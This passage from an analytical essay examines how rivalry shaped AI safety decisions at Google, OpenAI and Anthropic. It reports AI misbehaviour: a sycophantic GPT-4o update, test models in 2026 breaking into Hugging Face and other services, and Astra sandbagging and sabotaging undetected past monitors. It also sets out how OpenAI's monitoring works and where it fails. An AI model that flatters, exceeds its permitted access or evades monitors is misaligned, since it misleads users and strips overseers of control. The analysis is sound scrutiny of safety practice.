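Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors who had never raised the company's concerns. Google's Gemini was already on GenAI.mil, and in January Hegseth had announced that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, would join it. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. By June the department was testing models from all three companies as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

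Under the January memo, all of their contracts should have included "any lawful use" by July 8. A company could still add other kinds of protections. OpenAI's agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to his staff that later leaked. OpenAI had just taken his customer, so his opinion is not good evidence of how well the layer works. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

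The designation is narrower than Hegseth first announced. Government lawyers told the San Francisco court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, and even as a general tool for writing military software, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They also conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning all business between Anthropic and military contractors. The announcement still led more than a hundred corporate customers to contact Anthropic with worries about being associated with it, and one partner to switch to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

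The administration was divided. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported in early September that a senior Pentagon official stood by the exclusion after remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court also reverses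 this ruling, the surviving designation is enough to keep Claude out of the department's supply chain.

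## Google's response to ChatGPT

On November 30, 2022, OpenAI, then a small San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT. Within three weeks Google had declared a code red, because its managers feared that people might start asking a chatbot the questions they used to type into Google's search engine, a $149 billion business. Google already had a similar chatbot but had chosen not to release it.

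### Why Google held its chatbot back

Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern large language models, and the company had its own conversational model, LaMDA. At a company meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity with LaMDA. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, answered that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Entrepreneur. People rely on Google for correct answers, so a chatbot that made things up could hurt Google more than it would hurt OpenAI.

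Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave much the same explanation in a 2025 interview. He said the chatbot "still had a lot of issues" in 2022 and that the public would not have accepted it from Google (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*).

Google had been embarrassed before. In 2015 its photo service labeled pictures of a Black software developer and his friend as "gorillas", and three years later the company had blocked the search term instead of fixing the underlying technology. In 2020 and 2021 it pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its ethical AI team, after a dispute about fairness in its research. It then promised to double its AI ethics staff. Bureaucracy also slowed the company down. One former employee said Google's engineers found it so hard to get access to its best models that they often tried out ideas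 on other companies' models first.

Dean and Pichai both described the danger mainly as a risk to Google's reputation. A large enough threat to the company's revenue can easily outweigh that kind of caution. A company that held a model back because it might hurt people outside the company would have less reason to change its mind when a competitor released one.

### From the code red to Bard

In *A New Chat Bot Is a ‘Code Red’ for Google’s Search Business*, Grant and Metz (2022) compared the code red declaration to pulling a fire alarm. According to a New York Times report that a blog partly reposted as *ChatGPT, an OpenAI product could be the first real threat in decades* (2023), Pichai changed existing plans and invited Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, back to help after they had left the company mostly to him for years. The report also described a slide presentation that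 listed more than 20 products for 2023 and a version of search with chatbot features.

On January 20, 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced about 12,000 job cuts while it was speeding up AI development. ChatGPT was probably not the main cause, since the cuts followed a hiring spree during the pandemic and came amid worries about the economy.

In an internal memo, Google told one AI team to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT", according to a CNBC report cited by Fortune (2023). The memo is better evidence of motive than DARPA's proposals because it was written to direct staff, not to win funding. On February 6, Pichai announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA. He called it "experimental" and at first limited it to "trusted testers" (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). He also asked employees to spend two to four hours each improving its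 answers, according to HR Reporter's *Google workers question ethics of Bard chatbot*. Google opened Bard to the public in March.

The evidence that Google changed its standards for release is stronger than the evidence about how much fear moved the launch date. In the 2025 interview, Pichai said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later. If he meant a few months after ChatGPT came out, that is roughly when Bard launched anyway. But he may be remembering Google's plans too favorably, and Dean's comments in December 2022 do not sound as if the company was about to launch.

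### What employees told Bloomberg

That evidence comes mainly from an April 2023 Bloomberg investigation, which also ran in Insurance Journal as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Bloomberg's reporters spoke to 18 current and former workers and reviewed internal documents.

Employees who tested Bard before its release found serious faults. One called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving could kill someone. In February an employee posted a message that began "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed it, and many agreed that Bard got simple facts wrong.

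Google scored products' readiness for release in several categories. In December Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for upholding the company's AI principles that it might have to compromise to release products faster. Child safety would still require 100 percent, but she suggested that 80 or 85 percent, instead of 99, might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. Bloomberg did not explain how Google calculated these scores, so it is unclear how many more biased answers the lower standard would allow. Still, this is an unusually specific record of a company lowering a release standard within weeks of a rival's success.

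In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation in which they wrote that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that she overruled it. Employees also said that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment", as it did with Bard at launch.

Google's safety and ethics staff had little power to object to products. Two employees said ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except for some cloud products and sensitive subjects such as children and biometrics. Safety and ethics staff said managers had told them not to get in the way of generative AI products. The responsible-AI team lost at least three members in the January layoffs, including its head of governance and programs. Google also kept its AI teams apart and put new rules on internal mailing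 lists, which several employees saw as a way to police criticism.

Most of this fits the prediction by Staw and colleagues that a threatened group will restrict information and play down dissent. It also fits the idea that fear does the most damage where safeguards are newest. Google had been launching products for more than two decades, but many of its ethics reviews were recent and optional.

Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that applied its principles. Gennai said the launch wasn't solely her decision. She said she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with more training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Some employees thought Google had done enough testing and that Bard was safer than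 competing chatbots. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, saw "some positive changes" in the code red.

Gennai and the employees agree that reviewers raised serious risks and that Google released Bard anyway. They disagree about whether she dismissed the evaluation or passed it to more senior people to decide. Google has not published the evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell which of its warnings the company addressed before the launch. The harsh quotations describe a version of Bard that staff were still improving. The three departures do not show that Google singled out its responsible-AI team, because Bloomberg did not give the team's size and the layoffs affected the whole company.

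It is also unclear what a longer delay would have fixed. In an April 2023 interview quoted by Murray (2023), Pichai said that nobody in the field had yet solved the problem of chatbots giving false answers. A few more months of testing could not have made Bard reliable, but they might have been enough to stop it from giving advice on flying or diving, a much smaller job.

Bloomberg also reported a complaint from El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a former Google scientist, who said he co-wrote a paper in late 2022 arguing that large AI models cannot be both robust and private. He said Google questioned his participation under its name, so he published under his academic affiliation. He left in February 2023. This suggests tighter control over what researchers could publish, but it is one person's account, and Bloomberg did not say whether the dispute came before or after ChatGPT. Google had fallen out with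 Gebru and Mitchell over research two years earlier, so fear of OpenAI may have contributed little to any such tightening.

### Gemini and the public failures of 2024

Google later renamed Bard to Gemini, after the family of models it introduced in December 2023. In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, an anonymous former senior employee says that experts reviewing the chatbot under Google's AI principles had called it unsafe, and that Gennai edited their responses before sending the product to leadership. The source also says that some staff wanted to examine the data behind the chatbot, but managers refused because "we are losing to ChatGPT". Google replied that these were old claims from one person and did not accurately describe how it launches products.

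Although the article is about Gemini, it seems to describe the same Bard review that Bloomberg reported, and its source could be one of Bloomberg's 18 sources. It therefore adds little to the evidence that Google overruled its reviewers. The source's description of the review process is more useful. Requests came in through an online form with no alerts and usually no deadline, and some reviewers had no technical background. Product teams could refuse to work with the fairness team, and employees earned promotions by launching things. These weaknesses do not seem to have come from the code red, but they would have made it easier for a hurried manager to get past a review.

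In February 2024, Gemini's image generator drew intense criticism for producing historically inaccurate pictures of people. Google admitted it had "missed the mark" and switched the feature off. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, said engineers had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Later that year, AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, included advice to eat glue and rocks.

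The former employee said Google had stopped caring about fairness, but the image generator failed because engineers had applied a fairness measure too broadly. Google had tested both products too little against ordinary requests. Haste could explain that, but a company can also test badly when it doesn't feel threatened, and by then more than a year had passed since the code red.

### The weapons pledge and a late safety report

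In 2018 Google published AI principles that included a promise not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, explained the new principles in a Google post, *Responsible AI* (2025). They wrote that AI had grown since 2018 from a niche research topic into a technology nearly as common as the mobile phone. They also pointed to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead AI development, guided by values such as freedom and respect for human rights.

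The rivals in this argument are countries, not OpenAI. The reasoning is presumably that if democracies have to lead in AI, their armed forces need access to the best of it. That is a serious argument for working with the military, but a company can do so and still keep some limits on weapons. Anthropic worked with the Pentagon while refusing to support lethal autonomous warfare. Google also stood to make money from defense contracts, and within a year the Pentagon was offering Gemini to its staff. A public blog post isn't enough to distinguish fear of a foreign rival from ordinary commercial interest, so this is a weak example of fear changing a policy.

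Seven weeks later, Google released a leading model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the safety report it had promised. The model became available free to anyone on March 25, 2025, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. The safety report, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), is dated 22 days later, on April 16. It was six pages long, and one governance expert called it "meager". A longer report followed in late June.

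Google had made such promises three times. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish reports on all major new models, including the results of safety evaluations. It made similar commitments under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists the terms. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust".

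Google's head of product for Gemini had said in April that the release had no model card because the company considered it "experimental". Google had also called Bard experimental two years earlier. Because the public could already use both products, the label lowered Google's obligations to its users without limiting their exposure.

Google said it had tested the model before release. It later said that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks, including by the British government's AI Security Institute (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Without a report, nobody outside the company could check when the tests took place, though a late report doesn't prove that the tests were late.

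Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, blamed the delay on growing pressure on companies to be first and dominant. OpenAI and Meta also published late or thin safety reports that spring, which fits her explanation and a political one equally well. The new Trump administration had withdrawn its predecessor's AI order and made clear that it put growth ahead of safety rules. No internal Google document like the ChatGPT memo has emerged to show that fear of a competitor delayed Google's report.

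### Whether the alarm was right

The best defense of Google is that it was right to be alarmed and that its response worked. By late 2025 ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and many people treated it as synonymous with AI. Gemini had reached 650 million monthly users in October 2025, still fewer than ChatGPT had each week. In November Google released Gemini 3, which did well on tests of reasoning, mathematics and code, and built it into search the same day. Google's recovery led OpenAI to declare its own code red.

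OpenAI was clearly a strong competitor. The claim that it would have ruined Google's search business is harder to check than a count of Soviet missiles, because Google's response changed the outcome. The business survived, either because Google acted in time or because the danger was smaller than its managers believed.

Even if the alarm was justified, Google did not necessarily need to overrule its reviewers. The code red moved people and money into AI and also lowered the standard for release. Google's comeback came almost three years later with a different model, after Bard and the image generator had embarrassed it. Its research strength and the added resources seem more likely causes than the decision to launch Bard in March 2023 instead of, say, June. Some employees argued that early release improves a product because users find its faults. That may be true, but trusted testers could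 have found many of those faults too, and Google's own staff had already reported some of the worst.

Google also published more about safety as its position improved. It issued a report on Gemini 3 Pro under its published safety framework, which specifies the safeguards that particular capabilities require. The report covered weapons-related information, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, with an exploratory look at misalignment. This could mean that a company gives its testers more freedom when it feels less threatened, but the criticism of Gemini 2.5 Pro is at least as good an explanation.

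### What Google published about Gemini 4

Google announced its next flagship model on September 30, 2026, in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). The next day, it defended the model against claims that it struggled in real use, according to *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026). Kavukcuoglu announced the general release on October 13, and this time Google published a safety account the same day.

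Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, compared with six for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. It describes outside testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for cybersecurity and for harmful manipulation. It also covers whether the model might recognize a test and deliberately do badly. Google concluded that the model was automating some parts of AI research but not significantly speeding up the whole process.

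*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a shorter post, introduces Google's approach to safety and security for the model. The full report also covers the risk that people could lose control of the model, and assesses whether the model cheats, exploits loopholes in its instructions or oversteps them. Google still chose the tests and wrote the report itself, and the report's length does not guarantee that it includes any warnings that were overruled.

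## OpenAI's release races and its 2026 training pause

In December 2025, three years after ChatGPT alarmed Google, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red in response to Google's Gemini 3 and moved staff to work on ChatGPT. Eight months later the company halted some of its most advanced training because of what its own models had done and might be able to do. The two decisions are useful to compare because they were made under the same chief executive but responded to different threats, the code red to a rival threat and the halt to a system threat. OpenAI also had a record of hurried or mistaken releases before the code red.

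### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was the company's first big chance to use it.

OpenAI's leaders set the launch date, and the testers squeezed their evaluations for catastrophic risk into a single week, according to a Washington Post report republished by the Sun Journal. Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

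A representative of the testing team told the Post that a week was enough for the tests, although he agreed that the timing had been "squeezed". He had anticipated the problem, and in April he and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held rehearsals and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The fallback plan reduced the risk to the public, but it also protected the launch date, because OpenAI would have had a model to release in May either way.

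Testing extended beyond that week. More than 100 outside testers tried versions of the model between early March and late June, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, so some of this work continued after the launch. OpenAI published the card on August 8, almost three months after users got the model.

The employees blamed the launch date and did not name a competitor, so the episode is better evidence that OpenAI hurried than that it feared a rival. It still fits the idea that pressure does the most damage where safeguards are newest, since the framework was only a few months old. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" and promised to allow more time in future. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

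### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that proved sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company explained how this happened in an unusually frank post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to favor answers that score well. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

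Before the launch, the automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend hours talking to each new model, said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none identified the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company gave more weight to the users' approval and launched the update. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, knew by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

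Users' approval was poor evidence here because people tend to approve of flattery. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block future launches, even when the numbers look good.

Nothing in OpenAI's account ties the decision to a rival. There was no specific scare or sudden change of schedule, and a wish to please customers could explain the mistake. But Google's managers had also gone ahead with Bard over the objections of people who had tested it. At both companies, a launch could proceed on favorable signals while testers' doubts were treated as non-binding advice.

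### The code red over Gemini 3

Altman sent the code red memo on December 1, 2025, within weeks of Gemini 3's release. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote, according to Fortune (2025). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he called for a "surge" of work on the chatbot and told staff to delay autonomous AI agents and advertising. The marketing news site PPC Land reported that the postponed projects included agents for health and shopping and a personal assistant called Pulse.

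The memo's priorities were speed, reliability, personalization and the ability to answer a wider range of questions. Managers temporarily moved people between teams and held daily calls to track the work, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*.

The emergency sped up one product but delayed others. It postponed several major sources of income that OpenAI was counting on to break even by 2030, as Fortune (2025) later pointed out. It also held back agents, which raise harder safety questions than a chatbot that only answers because they can act on a user's behalf. This looks much like threat rigidity, since a company under pressure set aside its newer ventures, tightened control from the top and returned to the product it knew best.

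Altman also told staff to expect a new reasoning model the following week and said it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests, according to *OpenAI Declares 'Code Red' to Refocus ChatGPT*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. A model a week or so from release must have been largely finished when Altman wrote the memo, so the code red can't explain why OpenAI built it and could at most have affected the last few days of testing.

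There is no good evidence that OpenAI's code red reduced safety testing. On December 10, OpenAI warned that its coming models would probably pose a "high" cybersecurity risk and said it would set up a Frontier Risk Council of outside security specialists, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI wrote that month that the council would start with cybersecurity, move on to other dangerous capabilities, and advise on the company's tests and safeguards. Some safety work therefore went ahead during the emergency, but this doesn't show how long anyone tested GPT-5.2 or whether the temporary transfers took people away from testing. There is a record of a manager suggesting lower scores for release during Google's code red, but nothing comparable has come out about OpenAI's.

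Personalization may have been the riskiest item on the list. The sycophantic update had combined users' ratings with changes to how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations, and rushing to make the chatbot feel more personal could repeat that mistake. This risk is a reason to examine the testing closely, but it isn't evidence that anything went wrong.

The code red is otherwise one of the clearest cases of a rival threat changing a company's plans. It has a dated trigger, a departure from the earlier plan and an internal document directing staff. The fear also had a basis, since Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on industry benchmarks, and in August 2026 Altman admitted that OpenAI had fallen behind its own goals for pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox*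 (2026).

### The competitor clause

OpenAI had given itself a way to respond to careless rivals eight months before the code red. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, dated April 15, contains a competitor clause. It applies if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities at the framework's "High" or "Critical" level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, provided that it:

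- has rigorously confirmed that the release happened
- judges that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim

The reasoning is that one company's safeguards prevent less harm once an unprotected alternative exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people want a model's help with a cyberattack and OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of them. If a rival then offers an equally capable model that stops only 20 percent of attempts, 76 of those 95 can get help there. The number of people who get help rises from 5 to 81, and OpenAI can do little to prevent it.

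But the condition about overall risk still matters in the same example. If OpenAI weakened its safeguards until they stopped only 50 people, 50 would succeed at once and another 40 would succeed with the rival's model. That makes 90 instead of 81, and OpenAI would have to decide whether nine more successful attackers in every hundred is a "meaningful" increase.

The last condition should prevent two companies with the same clause from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because the company with the weaker safeguards could not cite the other as an excuse to weaken its own further. Both could still lower their safeguards to just above the level of the least careful company in the field.

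The clause is also fairly demanding as written. It applies only after another company has released its model, so a rumor about a rival's plans is not enough. Competitors' conduct can affect ordinary launches more easily. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, decides whether the safeguards for such a launch are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already create. The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge that judgment publicly.

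OpenAI's leadership appoints the panel, which only advises. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, which a board committee can review and the board can reverse. The chief executive, who declared the code red, would therefore also decide whether a rival's conduct justified weaker safeguards. During the missile gap, the Air Force's estimates at least had to appear beside those of the Army and Navy.

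The framework was much stricter about OpenAI's own most dangerous models. If a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI would have to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI had no such model and expected to revise the framework before building one.

### How the pause unfolded

In July 2026, several OpenAI models under test gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and of four other services. OpenAI's researchers took about a week to discover this, according to Yang's *OpenAI Continues to Pause Frontier Model Training*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that the company had monitoring tools that could have caught the activity. OpenAI had not used them on that test because it had underestimated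 the system.

The Air Force, which stood to gain from a high count of Soviet missiles, had made the opposite mistake and overestimated the number. A company that has to spend computing power and time on extra monitoring gains from a low estimate of its own model's danger.

OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then reviewed each run to decide whether it could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many ways of doing a task and training strengthens whatever behavior is rewarded, which can include cheating.

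In the first week of August, OpenAI became worried about Astra, a model in development that had played no part in the July incident. Astra had done so well in internal coding and cybersecurity tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI continued the internal work on Astra that met stricter security requirements and paused the rest.

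OpenAI disclosed the two-week halt on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers trained smaller models and looked for more evidence that the safeguards worked. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the halt was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. Other research and work on customer products continued.

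It is debatable whether this amounted to the "halt" in the framework, because some work on Astra never stopped. OpenAI could argue that on August 7 it had not confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, only failed to rule it out, or that its new security requirements were the safeguards the rule specified. But it had drawn up those requirements in a hurry. It had also expected to revise the framework before reaching this point, and was still rewriting it on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

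### What the monitoring costs

Before July, OpenAI monitored only the work it considered riskiest. The new monitoring system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluation that involves tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. It also covers all other tool use by Astra.

Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which read the model's written reasoning and examine its actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a serious concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the work.

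OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the monitored models use to produce their output, which is called inference. If monitored inference made up half of a lab's computing, the monitoring would add about 10 percent to the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI would not bill customers for it.

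The monitoring still permanently takes up a lot of computing power at a company that had recently declared a "code red" over its competitors. A rival that skipped it could do a fifth more work with the same chips, which makes the system an obvious target for cuts in the next code red.

### Astra's release

Yang reported that at the August 18 announcement, Mia Glaese, who works on safety and alignment at OpenAI, warned that the company was still a long way from normal. Ten days later, OpenAI restarted the large run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, stated that the new safety and security requirements were in place, though the company was still holding back some smaller experiments. It also confirmed that Astra was Critical. During testing, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

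OpenAI released the model on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first warning. A limited set of organizations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in several ways. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of disguised requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, against 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI also built a test modeled on the July incident, in which the models had extremely hard tasks and could reach decoy systems they had no permission to touch. Without the usual safeguards, Sol targeted the decoys in 56 percent of runs where it had instructions to develop exploits, while Astra never did.

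The last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. In a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 9, OpenAI said that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Astra was also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and some of its sabotage got past them. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in code. Still, much of the expensive new monitoring relies on reading a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI released a model on which that method works less well.

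| | Code red, December 2025 | Training pause, summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What OpenAI feared | Losing ground to Gemini 3 and other rivals | Unauthorized or harmful actions by its own models |
| What it delayed | Advertising, agents and Pulse | Reinforcement learning, and Astra work below the new security standard |
| What gained staff or computing | ChatGPT | Alignment research, monitoring and security |
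| Next major model | GPT-5.2, 10 days after the memo | GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the Critical warning |
| Best evidence of motive | A leaked internal memo | Public statements |

### Why OpenAI paused

OpenAI's preferred explanation is that it followed its own rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the August 7 slowdown as required by the Preparedness Framework. This explanation fits the restrictions on Astra well. OpenAI had written the Critical threshold long before it had a model that might cross it, and the wording it applied in 2026 closely matches that of April 2025. Cautious staff can cite such a rule when others want to continue.

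The rule doesn't explain the rest of the pause as well. OpenAI shut down its riskiest research runs immediately after the July incident, before reaching any conclusion about Astra. The two-week halt applied to its latest models generally, and Pachocki said some of the new protections went beyond what the framework called for.

The incident better explains the timing and breadth of the response. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and Altman said much the same in an interview for Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) in TIME. According to the newsletter The Deep View, he attributed the decision to research showing "various degrees of misalignment" in the company's most powerful models, which were also improving faster than expected. The company has a reason to prefer this version, because a planned response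 looks better than a forced one. But in its system card for Astra, it describes the strict controls on training as following the incident and addressing weaknesses it exposed. The research findings alone would probably have produced a slower and narrower response.

Staff pressure may also have contributed to the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists the recent departures of Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and of Joshua Achiam, Sandhini Agarwal and Chloé Bakalar, who had all held senior posts in safety, alignment or ethics. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. According to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), some people in the industry also credited an open letter on pacing signed by more than 1,100 employees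 of leading labs. These explanations are plausible, but no published document or firsthand account shows that the departures or the letter changed the decision.

The most cynical explanation for the pause is that OpenAI wanted to look responsible before selling shares to the public. It was reportedly preparing for a trillion-dollar stock offering, and Nolan observed that OpenAI and Anthropic now seemed to be competing over which was more attentive to safety. Altman told a reporter he wanted people to see OpenAI as "the most responsible company", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). But a pause can also put investors off, because it delays products and shows that the company had trouble controlling its technology. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had said days earlier that it did not need to pause. If OpenAI had cared only about appearances, it could have announced new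 rules without stopping its largest training run or accepting a 20 percent monitoring overhead.

Reputation and safety are also hard to separate when the product itself is the danger. Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, argued in *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (2026) that "safety is the product", because OpenAI would not last long selling systems that customers could not rely on. If he is right, commercial interest would favor a pause whenever a failure is public and customers can imagine it happening to them, but it would do much less about a danger that customers never see.

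Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign and a possible model for later cases. In her view, pacing means that labs give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than delaying for a fixed period. OpenAI's decision to hold the large run until its new requirements were in place fits that description. Freedman also considered the effort legitimate, but he thought its length and strength would depend on market pressure and on the difficulty of verifying alignment inside a company.

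Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the slowdowns "a good first step" but wanted pacing that was predictable and that outsiders could verify, rather than decided case by case. He also thought the labs still lacked serious measures to prevent such incidents. The Michael Dukakis Institute praised OpenAI for disclosing facts against its own interest but objected that the company had both set the "Critical" threshold and judged whether it was met. OpenAI did bring in the research group Redwood Research, which concluded that the models had been pursuing a high score rather than a longer-term scheme. METR, an independent evaluator, was also to review the incident.

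Those reviews can test OpenAI's account of what went wrong in July, but they can't show how long it would wait if waiting did it more harm. Parts of the pause lasted only weeks, and OpenAI ended it with a model that it said surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. The company has not yet had to decide whether to keep its safeguards when the delay would lose it the lead.

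## Anthropic's pause commitment and its removal

Six months before OpenAI paused part of its training, Anthropic withdrew a promise to do the same if its own safeguards were not ready. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic in 2021 because of a system threat, the dangers of advanced AI. But the company withdrew the promise mainly because of a rival threat, as it expected less careful developers to take the lead while it waited.

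### The argument for staying at the frontier

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, described Anthropic's approach as a middle way. Refusing to build AI would give up its benefits or leave the technology to "authoritarian powers", he wrote, while building it too fast would be reckless. The case for building the most advanced models depends on four premises:

1. Other organizations will build very powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
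2. The ones that would lead if Anthropic stopped are less careful.
3. A careful company at the frontier can lower the total risk through its research, its example and its influence on policy.
4. These benefits outweigh whatever the company adds to the speed of the race.

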